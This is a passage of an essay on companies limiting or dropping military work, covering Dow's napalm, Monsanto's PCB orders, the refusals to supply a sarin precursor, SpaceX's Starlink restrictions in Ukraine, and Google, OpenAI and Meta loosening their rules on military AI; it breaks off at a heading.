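Napalm is a sticky jelly made from petrol, used in firebombs. In 1965 the Air Force invited Dow to bid on a new version containing polystyrene, a plastic that Dow made in large amounts. The contract was worth about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of sales, according to the company's president, H. D. Doan, in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow* (1967). TIME's *Students Ire Against Fire* reported that about 100 of Dow's 35,000 employees worked on napalm.

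In 1966 the largest napalm supplier was not Dow but United Technology Center, which had a plant in Redwood City, California. The historian Amy Hay (2011) writes in *Dow Chemical vs. 'Coercive Utopians'* that antiwar protests led the other manufacturers to stop making napalm, which left Dow as the only producer. Dow therefore could not argue that another company would immediately supply the napalm if it refused, and Doan did not try to.

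Dow's early statements avoided the moral question. The company called itself a supplier and "not a policy maker", and said that "simple good citizenship" required it to provide what the military felt it needed. Protesters replied that German industrialists at Nuremberg had pleaded they were only following orders.

In 1967 Doan gave a more serious answer, writing that a company able to make what soldiers needed in wartime should make it. He rejected the comparison with Germany, arguing that the American government answered to its people and that Dow had made its own moral judgement of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said Dow would withdraw that support from a despotic government, and was willing to be judged if its choice later proved wrong. He quoted soldiers who said napalm had saved American lives, and a letter from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara denying that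 American forces used it indiscriminately.

Doan accepted that a supplier is responsible for what it supplies, a point missing from the earlier "good citizenship" statement. But he could imagine Dow refusing only if American democracy ended, so nothing the Air Force did with napalm in Vietnam would have been grounds for refusal. Dow's evidence about how the Air Force used napalm came from McNamara, whose Defense Department was the buyer.

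### What the protests achieved

In 1966, the first demonstrators urged shoppers to boycott Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic film. Students then protested against the company's recruiters, who planned more than 11,000 interviews at 330 colleges in the 1967–68 school year. Dow's recruiters stayed on campus even as military and CIA recruiters moved off. In Los Angeles, Dow's recruiters escaped a crowd through a back window. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police broke up a sit-in and at least 65 people were injured. Hay counts 500 demonstrations on 300 campuses by the end of that year.

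Doan found no effect on sales, and the number of interviews had risen. He worried more about the long run, because people who had never thought about Dow now knew it only for napalm. The chairman, Carl Gerstacker, admitted in November 1967 that the protests had hurt the company and taken up much of its time. The directors had already reconsidered the contract once and decided to continue. In May 1968 antiwar groups arranged a lecture for them on what napalm did to people, and the board voted to renew the contract, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*.

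Dow's napalm contract ended quietly a year later. TIME's *Dow Drops Napalm* reported that students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter over napalm months after the company had stopped making it. According to the database, Dow lost the bidding, and nobody knows whether the protests played a part. Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a California newspaper article, says that Dow gave up the work because of bad publicity. A lost bid seems more likely, since Dow kept boasting that it had withstood the pressure. But Dow could have deliberately bid too high to get rid of a small contract without admitting that it wanted to.

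The military continued to receive napalm after the contract passed to a subsidiary of the American Electric Company in Long Beach. Protesters began planning demonstrations there.

Some of Dow's shareholders tried to limit napalm sales when its directors would not. In 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, a civil rights group that owned a few shares, proposed that Dow sell napalm only with reasonable assurance that the buyer would not use it on human beings. According to the SEC Historical Society, Dow kept the proposal off the shareholders' ballot and the SEC declined to intervene. The committee wanted the rule in the company's charter, which would have prevented later directors from dropping it without a shareholder vote.

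In July 1970 an appeals court found the SEC's decision "extremely dubious" and told the agency to reconsider. Dow put the proposal to a shareholder vote in 1971, and less than 3 per cent supported it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1972), which dismissed the case as moot. Dow had stopped making napalm more than two years earlier. The vote showed that few shareholders opposed the directors' refusal to adopt a limit.

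### Monsanto and the PCB orders

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are industrial chemicals that resist fire and persist in the environment for a very long time. Monsanto sold them under the name Aroclor. It was the only American producer and sold an average of 33 million pounds a year domestically from about 1972 to 1975, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1976).

As evidence of pollution grew, Monsanto set up a committee to decide what to do. The *Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee* (1969) list its aims as continuing sales and profits, continuing to develop new uses, and protecting the company's image. By 1972 Monsanto had stopped selling Aroclor 1242, one of its PCBs, for some purposes. Monsanto's *Visit at Aerovox Corporation* (1972) notes that the company still supplied PCBs for electrical capacitors and transformers, where a government task force still thought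 them necessary. Monsanto was therefore refusing only certain uses of a chemical it still made, which is the kind of limit that the DPA's regulations protect least.

Emerson and Cuming, a Massachusetts company, placed an order with a defence priority rating for 3,000 pounds of Aroclor 1242, for one of the uses Monsanto had given up. On 14 November 1972 the U.S. Department of Commerce (1972) directed Monsanto, under section 101, to accept the order, ship 600 pounds within a week and ship 600 more each week until it had filled the order. Monsanto had presumably already refused the buyer, since the department would not otherwise have needed to intervene.

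W. B. Papageorge, Monsanto's manager of environmental protection, replied three days later. He explained that the company had voluntarily stopped such sales because of environmental concerns and that the Commerce Department had approved the policy. He questioned the wisdom of the directive when, as he understood it, "alternate acceptable materials are available". The objection was sensible, but it would not excuse a firm under today's regulation. Papageorge did not refuse, however. He set out procedures for the buyer to follow and enclosed papers for it to sign, and Monsanto presumably then shipped the chemical.

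In July 1974 the department directed Monsanto to send three 55-gallon drums of Aroclor 1242 to the missile division of Raytheon, a defence contractor. Monsanto could legally insist on its standard terms, and it answered that it could comply if Raytheon accepted them, including a "Special Undertaking by Purchasers of Polychlorinated Biphenyls".

The undertaking was almost certainly the indemnity that Monsanto had been getting from its other PCB customers since 1972, a promise to cover its costs from any claims against it over the chemicals. Monsanto, now owned by the German company Bayer, is suing General Electric and five other former customers to enforce those promises (Bayer, *PCB Litigation*). In July 2026 a judge kept the case in federal court, agreeing with the customers that they had acted under federal direction (Mealey's, *Judge Keeps Monsanto's Indemnification Suit Against GE, Others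 In Federal Court*, 2026).

Monsanto's demand for an indemnity suggests that it worried mainly about liability, since an indemnity changes who pays for pollution but does nothing to keep PCBs out of a river. The 1969 minutes and the millions of pounds of PCBs that Monsanto was still selling to other customers support the same reading. Conscience may still have played some part in the company's conduct in 1972. It had given up sales that were still legal, and if the government had taken Papageorge's advice and used another material, less of the chemical would have reached the environment. Bayer's *Managing and Mitigating the U.S. PCB Litigation Risk* adds that Monsanto stopped making PCBs voluntarily in 1977, two years before the EPA banned them. But Congress had passed the law behind the ban in 1976, so Monsanto had reason to expect it.

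The letters of 1972 and 1974 were exhibits in litigation. Their stamps begin with "DX", which usually marks a defendant's exhibit, so Monsanto's own lawyers may have chosen them to show that the company had objected and the government had insisted. They are good evidence of what each side wrote, but other letters might make Monsanto look less reluctant.

In 1972 Monsanto treated an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a new source of legal risk. Its current owner, Bayer, has more reason to like the act. In February 2026 President Trump used it to order continued production of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, over which Bayer has paid more than $11 billion in settlements. Legal Planet's *More Pesticides Please* (2026) argues that the purpose of the order was to free manufacturers from worrying about liability.

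### Mobay, Occidental and the ingredient for sarin

By 1990 poison gas was much harder to defend than napalm had been in 1967. President Nixon had renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons in 1969, and the United States then made none for 18 years. After the use of gas in the Iran-Iraq war, a number of mostly Western governments formed the Australia Group in 1984 to control exports of precursors, the ordinary industrial chemicals also used to make chemical weapons. By December 1989 the United States required a licence to export any of fifty such chemicals to certain countries, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors.

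Thionyl chloride is a poison gas precursor that manufacturers also use in pesticides and plastics. In 1989 Washington pressed a German firm and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons to Iran. Officials in Dubai found part of the cargo on a ship and sent it back to Bombay, as the Los Angeles Times' *Poison Gas Cargo Barred* reported.

The US Army wanted the same chemical, thionyl chloride, for a new artillery shell. The shell held two less dangerous chemicals in separate canisters and mixed them in flight to form the nerve agent sarin. The army needed thionyl chloride to make the contents of one canister and had been using a stock from the 1950s. That stock ran out in January 1990, and production at the Pine Bluff arsenal in Arkansas stopped. The Pentagon had until 2 June to find 160,000 pounds of the chemical or risk losing $47 million in funding, according to Newsweek's *A Chemical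 Reaction* (1990).

Mobay of Pittsburgh and Occidental Chemical of Dallas were the only American companies that made thionyl chloride in such quantities. Both refused to sell, citing company policies against contributing to chemical weapons. Mobay spokesman Gerd Wilcke told TIME that it was "not ethical to get involved" in things that could end up in such weapons.

The companies also had reputations to protect. Mobay belonged to Bayer, which the authorities in Cologne were investigating for selling Iran equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons. In a study summarised by HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, the political scientist Karen Winzoski traces the whole industry's reluctance to the Vietnam War. Seven makers of the herbicide Agent Orange had agreed in 1984 to pay $180 million to veterans and their families. She also mentions that people in the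 industry still remembered the hostile reception of Dow's recruiters. Dow did not give in to the protests in the 1960s, but they may have contributed to other chemical companies' reluctance twenty years later.

The firms also had little money to lose by refusing. Winzoski suggests that the $124.5 million on offer for the programme, much of it meant for state-run plants, was perhaps too little to tempt an industry with sales of $295 billion. But the industry's refusals began before the press coverage. When the army and the Pentagon approached large chemical companies about nerve gas ingredients in the early 1980s, all of them refused, so the government began building its own plant at Pine Bluff.

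### The order that never came

On 27 March 1990 the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering using the DPA to make the two companies sell. A spokesman said the next step could be up to the Commerce Department, which had not yet issued a directive. He added that the army was looking for other sources, according to the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990). The administration argued that the country needed a supply of chemical weapons to deter others from using them until a treaty banned them. Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought forcing the sale would make it hard to ask other countries to stop their own production.

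Nearly four weeks later, officials were still considering whether to invoke the act. In September, GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) reported that the army might be unable to use its new plant because thionyl chloride was so hard to get, which suggests that the government had not ordered the only two large producers to supply it. Winzoski's study confirms that the Pentagon never invoked the act. She thinks the Pentagon expected the companies to use a court battle to show the public that the army, not the chemical industry, was responsible for nerve gas.

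### Did the refusal end production?

On 1 June 1990, the day before the army's deadline, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Winzoski argues that the companies had left Bush no alternative. In the autumn of 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had proposed that both countries stop production, and Bush had refused. Bush offered to stop only in May 1990, when the army could not get its thionyl chloride. Relations between the two countries were already improving when he refused, so that improvement cannot fully explain why he changed his position.

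The army would have missed Congress's conditions even with all the thionyl chloride it wanted. By the end of August, Marquardt, which supplied the canisters, had delivered only 40.5 per cent of one component for the 1988 production run. GAO expected it to finish no earlier than January 1991, but Congress had made the $47 million depend on clearing the backlog by October. The new plant at Pine Bluff was ten months late, and the army had not yet accepted it. A Senate aide said Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programme if the Pentagon had not (Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*).

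The refusal probably made the concession easier for Bush, since he was giving up shells the army could not fill. It may also have prevented a last batch. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had decided to let production run until the current contract ended or the agreement took effect, which officials expected in early 1991, but the army could do little with that time without thionyl chloride. The agreement and the mood in Congress did more to end the programme permanently than the refusal did.

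### Why the government compelled only Monsanto

The law does not explain the different outcomes. All three companies made the product, sold it to other customers and objected to a particular use, so an order against Mobay or Occidental would have had much the same legal basis as the one against Monsanto.

The lack of a substitute supplier does not explain why the government compelled Monsanto in 1972 but held back in 1990. In 1972, according to Monsanto, other materials would have done, whereas in 1990 the government had no other domestic source. It might have bought thionyl chloride abroad, since the shipment Iran had ordered was more than three times what the army needed, but it had just spent months telling foreign firms not to sell the chemical for weapons.

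Ordering a company to sell was much riskier politically in 1990. The Commerce Department could send Monsanto a letter about a few drums of industrial fluid without anyone outside the two organisations noticing. An order to sell a nerve gas ingredient would have been front-page news while the president was calling for worldwide chemical disarmament. The companies' policy also matched what the government was demanding of everyone else. Official approval alone did not protect such a policy, though, because the Commerce Department had also approved Monsanto's policy before directing the company to break it.

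Monsanto was also easier to satisfy, because its main worry was being sued, and a buyer could address that by signing an indemnity. Wilcke had said that the work was unethical, so Mobay could hardly have offered to do it on the same terms.

The government never forced Mobay and Occidental to choose between keeping their policies and being prosecuted. In August 1990 Iraq, which had used gas against Iran, invaded Kuwait, and American troops began preparing to fight an army that might use gas on them. If Iraq had invaded in March, while the Pentagon was still considering an order, officials would have had a much stronger argument for issuing it.

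## SpaceX and the military use of Starlink

Mobay could keep its thionyl chloride out of nerve gas only by refusing to sell it, because it could not control the chemical after it left the factory. SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk founded and controls, can change or switch off its Starlink internet service at any time. Starlink connects small ground terminals to satellites in low orbit. SpaceX began sending terminals to Ukraine shortly after Russia invaded in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army was soon using them to fight.

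### The refusal over Crimea

In 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones that relied on Starlink. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had secretly ordered his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused their request to extend it.

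The Washington Times (2023) described the refusal as reaffirming an existing policy, while Snopes (2023) read Musk's reply as effectively admitting that he had decided to prevent an attack. Both descriptions fit the corrected account. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk as saying that if he had agreed, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". That moral reason makes the refusal a self-imposed limit. But Musk has also said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, in which case he was partly obeying the law.

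According to the Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026), Musk ordered a Starlink blackout in regions such as Kherson and Donetsk in 2022, again citing the risk of Russian escalation. This is harder to defend than declining to extend service, because a blackout takes away something soldiers may be relying on at that moment.

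### "Never meant to be weaponized"

SpaceX stated a more general limit on 8 February 2023. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink was "never meant to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways outside any agreement. Roulette (2023), in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*, reported that the company had taken steps to stop the Ukrainian military from controlling drones with Starlink. Shotwell would not describe the steps. She told journalists that the contract was meant for humanitarian purposes, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site.

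Shotwell's concern was reasonable for a company that sells internet access to households in many countries. In remarks quoted by Breaking Defense (2023), she said that connectivity helps people in a conflict but that a supplier wants to be careful about how they use it. Her explanation was less convincing as a general principle, because the US Army had recently used Starlink in experiments meant to speed up firing on targets. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out this contradiction.

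A few months earlier, SpaceX had wanted the US government to pay more of the cost of Ukraine's service. Because the service continued, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, inferred that Washington had agreed to pay at least part of the cost. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine.

In 2015 Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. He signed both as an individual, and SpaceX adopted no such policy.

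### Control by area, account and speed

SpaceX can enforce limits on Starlink after it has sold a terminal. It can choose which areas its satellites serve. It did not serve Crimea in 2022, and Ukrainian forces have never been able to use Starlink over Russia itself, according to *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. SpaceX can also block individual terminals, because each one needs an account and the company knows where each one is. An engineer interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* saw no technical obstacle to shutting out Russian users this way.

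The third control is a speed limit. By January 2026 Russia was putting Starlink terminals on attack drones, and Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to stop it. The company made terminals disconnect above 75 kilometres an hour, which is slower than Russian strike drones usually fly. Musk confirmed the new restrictions on 1 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group.

Ukraine also drew up a "white list" of authorised terminals so that SpaceX could block the rest. More than 50,000 terminals were operating in the country, officials told The Record, a cybersecurity news site. SpaceX exempted special military accounts from the cap of 75 kilometres an hour because some Ukrainian drones also need to fly faster than that. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian attacks fell along parts of the front after the blocking, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says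 Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an interest in saying so, but the speed of Kyiv's request suggests the problem was serious.

SpaceX can see where a Starlink terminal is and how fast it is moving, and can cut it off within seconds. Dow and Monsanto could not have checked on their customers or stopped them in this way. An AI developer can also limit what customers do by building restrictions into its model, as Anthropic did before its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

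But location and speed do not reveal what a drone is for. A speed cap that stops a drone from hitting a supply depot also stops one from chasing an incoming missile or drone. SpaceX's ability to enforce a limit also did not guarantee that it would do so consistently. In October 2026, more than three and a half years after Shotwell said the company had acted against drone use, Musk was still complaining that Ukraine used Starlink for drone strikes.

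### Starshield

SpaceX announced Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces, in December 2022, two months before Shotwell's speech. It is more secure than Starlink, and according to Militarnyi, the US Defense Department manages it. Ukraine's access became public in December 2024. Germany reportedly pays for the current contract, which runs to April 2027.

Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukrainian pilots use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles from the front. SpaceX said it did not want Starlink used for strikes like these. The two products can also share equipment, since Militarnyi refers to Starlink terminals with Starshield accounts. For a drone crew, the difference between the civilian and military products may therefore be how SpaceX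 has registered the terminal.

SpaceX's American defence business has also grown quickly. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded it about $5.9 billion in satellite launches. In May 2026 SpaceX won $2.29 billion for a satellite communications network and $4.16 billion for tracking aircraft from space, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026). The communications network will carry data for weapon systems such as Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, as Host explains in *A Closer Look at the USSF's Space Data Network Backbone* (2026). In September the Space Force gave SpaceX authority over the network's design, according to SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026).

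None of these contracts contradicts what Shotwell said about Starlink, but a drone project that SpaceX entered in early 2026 is harder to reconcile with what Musk had signed. SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, joined a secretive Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The six-month contest offered $100 million in prizes. Competitors had to turn spoken commands into instructions for many drones at once, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site.

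In the 2018 pledge, Musk had promised not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Entering the contest did not by itself break that promise, because a swarm that follows a person's orders does not necessarily choose whom to kill. But software that coordinates many armed drones is a large part of what a lethal autonomous weapon would need, so Musk was at the least now interpreting his promise narrowly.

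### The speed cap of October 2026

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield accounts began losing their connections, some at only 72 kilometres an hour. SpaceX had given no warning. The next day the cut-off speed rose to about 160 kilometres (100 miles) an hour, still only half the speed at which some of the drones had been flying. The first cut-offs came at speeds so close to the February cap that the military accounts may have lost their exemption from it. Kirill Lyukov, who runs drone technology at a Ukrainian charity, suspected American political pressure but told Militarnyi that he could not rule out a software fault.

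President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, because diesel prices were high and the midterm elections were close. The speed cap could not have prevented those attacks directly, since Starshield does not work over Russia. If someone in Washington ordered the cap because of the attacks, it was to punish Ukraine.

Accounts conflict over who was responsible for the speed limits. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and set any speed limits. Reuters reported on 22 October that the order had come from inside the White House, but a senior American official denied that Trump had made any such request (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). The Telegraph reported that Musk himself had initiated the limits, according to *Сенатори США закликали посилити контроль за SpaceX через обмеження Starlink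 в Україні* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site h.ua.

Trump announced on 22 October that Musk had lifted the cap, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had asked him to. If the military controlled Starshield, the president could have ordered a general to lift the cap. He apparently asked Musk instead, which suggests that SpaceX had more say than Musk admitted, although asking the owner directly may just have been quicker.

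On 24 October Musk acknowledged restricting the civilian service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). He wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of use by flying "offensive drone strikes", that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" the week before, and that Starlink was only for "civilian or defensive use". Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms. The published terms are stricter than Musk's summary, stating that Starlink is not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk's wording would allow an interceptor drone, which is a defensive weapon, but the published terms would not, so customers cannot be sure where the limit lies.

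President Zelensky said the same day that both services were back to the speeds Ukraine needed, but one of his advisers said the 100-mph cap remained. By 12 November Ukraine was reporting renewed limits on Starshield, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). Zelensky said interceptors lost contact with their pilots above 100 mph and so could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which were hitting electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of these drones that month, twelve times as many as in August.

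SpaceX told the news site Axios that it had made no change (EconoTimes, *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits*, 2026), and it blamed a technical issue when Kyiv complained. Zelensky did not believe the company, and on 24 November he was still accusing it of limiting the service (NV, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, 2026). In early December, nobody had publicly established who was responsible for the Starshield cap (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

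### Did SpaceX narrow its limit?

A critic could say that SpaceX narrowed its limit by giving the restricted work a different name. In 2023 the company objected to Ukrainian soldiers using its satellites for drone strikes. By 2026 soldiers were using the satellites this way, sometimes with the same terminals, and SpaceX was being paid for a military product. On this reading, Starlink's terms of use still contain the limit, but it rules out very little work for SpaceX.

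SpaceX's defenders can answer that the company never promised to stay out of war. Shotwell spoke about one commercial service and the agreement under which Ukraine received it. By then, SpaceX had long been a military contractor and had already announced Starshield. In October 2026, it was still trying to prevent the use of Starlink for offensive strikes, and drew heavy criticism for it.

The dates support the defenders, since SpaceX could hardly have created Starshield to escape a limit that it stated two months later. SpaceX has also kept its limit on Starlink, which it still enforces, though unevenly. But this defence does not address the reason Musk gave over Crimea, which was that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. A company that carries the signal for a strike is about as involved whether the customer has bought Starlink or Starshield. Starshield does change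 who makes the decision, at least on paper. DuPont made a similar arrangement in 1942, under which the government took full responsibility for the plutonium once DuPont had delivered it.

### One owner and an ally's war

In 2023, Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, responded to the Crimea story by saying that civilians and children were dying because Starlink had been unavailable. Many American politicians object more broadly that no single businessman should decide where an ally can fight. Musk was to control 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX after its 2026 share offering, according to Semafor, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the offering, says that he can elect a majority of the board through his own class of shares. At Albright and Wilson in 1915, the other directors overruled a chairman who objected to war work. Nobody at SpaceX can overrule Musk if he refuses to help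 an army or later reverses that refusal.

Musk replies that SpaceX has done far more to defend Ukraine than any other private company, and that decisions about Starshield belong to the US government. He has a point about Crimea. A private company should not have to join a particular attack on a nuclear power's fleet just because it supplies the attacker with internet access. But his critics' best argument, if it is true, is his own statement in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front would "collapse immediately" if Starlink went off, which he called a fact and not a threat.

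Government control was meant to address worries about Musk's power over Starlink, which a congressional aide told the Associated Press were part of the reason for creating Starshield. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, wants systems like it to be under the government's sole control, and wants Congress to fund more competition among satellite makers. An elected president has a better claim than Musk to make such decisions, though Ukrainians elected neither of them. In October, neither would accept responsibility for the slowdown. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out who had ordered it, and he declined on 27 October. His office told them it was a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

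Ukraine had no viable alternative to Starlink in 2023, as another Fortune (2023) article observed, so SpaceX's refusals had a real effect. They also gave its customers a reason to seek other providers. After the October slowdown, the Finnish satellite company Iceye said it would work with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry on satellite communications that Ukraine could control itself. SpaceX had warned investors of a related risk, that foreign customers might avoid a company they saw as "closely aligned with the U.S. government or military", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

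## Google, OpenAI and Meta relax their limits on military work

DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons as an organisation, while Elon Musk signed only for himself. Google published its own limits on weapons and surveillance in June 2018, and OpenAI and Meta later wrote rules against military use of their models. Between January 2024 and February 2025, all three companies relaxed those limits, although no government had ordered them to.

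### Project Maven

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly required that its technology not be used for military purposes or surveillance. The companies never published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition covered all of Google or only DeepMind, or who could have enforced it.

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google took a contract on the project. One of its executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that colleagues hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Google called the software non-offensive because it only flagged images for a person to review.

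Many employees thought this was too close to choosing targets. In April 2018 thousands of them signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Kelleher (2018) writes in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned the next month, though other reports at the time counted about a dozen. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract and published its pledge a few days later.

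The protest succeeded partly because the contract was still small and Google's AI engineers were hard to replace. Project Maven continued because other companies, including the software firm Palantir, took over the work.

### What Google promised in 2018

Google said it would not design or deploy four kinds of AI application. Two were "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

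Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written a letter from academics opposing Google's military work, called the company's promise on weapons "really strong". He thought the wording on surveillance was too open to interpretation, because norms differ around the world and Google had not explained who would decide what those norms were (Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*).

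The pledge on weapons also did not clearly rule out another Project Maven. Software that finds a lorry in a video is not a weapon, and Google could have argued that it does not "directly" facilitate injury if an officer later decides whether to bomb the lorry. Google planned to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available, which made the argument that someone else will supply it part of the policy. It called the principles "concrete standards" but also promised a "willingness to adapt" its approach.

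### Cloud contracts under the pledge

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The pledge may have cost Google a lot of money, although it might not have won the contract.

Google soon returned to this market. In 2020 it became one of five cloud suppliers to the CIA and other American intelligence agencies. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google and three competitors to share up to $9 billion of cloud orders. None of these deals clearly broke the pledge, because customers can use rented computing power for payroll as well as intelligence work. Google insisted that Nimbus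 was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons.

In April 2024 some employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to protest against Nimbus, and the company fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted work. In May about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking for an end to military contracts. Google kept the contracts. Its staff had less power than in 2018, because Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and the contracts were worth far more than the $9 million it had given up over Maven.

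### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

OpenAI changed its rules a year before Google did. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons", but dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI had not announced the change when The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported it on 12 January. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the revision only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

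An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to do national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, it had been unclear whether the word "military" ruled this out. That was a fair reason to change the wording, because few people who object to military AI are thinking of software that protects hospitals and power stations. But OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity.

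Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defence market. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the rule would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the company avoided weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems that direct it.

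The old ban may never have been very firm. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and it later dropped the ban before any large military contract had publicly tested it.

In late 2024 OpenAI set out its case for national security work, mentioning DARPA and a research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. That December it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Some employees objected internally, but OpenAI considered the project consistent with its ban on weapons because the aim was to protect people from drones. By June 2025 its head of federal partnerships was working on four projects, covering the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025).

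### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models if they follow its acceptable use policy. The policy's prohibited uses included "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies, including those working on "defense and national security applications", and to their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta soon extended the exception to close American allies.

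Meta kept the general ban in its policy, so it narrowed its limit rather than dropping it. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older version of Llama for military use without permission.

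That report showed the weakness of Meta's original rule. Once someone has downloaded a model, Meta cannot see what they do with it or switch it off, whereas SpaceX can switch off a Starlink terminal. American defence contractors have lawyers who check licence terms, so the ban mainly restrained the companies Meta would have been most willing to supply. This is a strong argument for the exception if Meta was concerned about who would gain from the technology, but it would not persuade someone who thought AI should not be used in war at all.

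Meta gives Llama away, so it had little direct revenue to gain. But it had reason to want the government's goodwill because, like DuPont in 1950, it was defending itself against an antitrust suit that could have broken it up. In May 2025 it went further and announced that it would work with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

### Google drops its pledge

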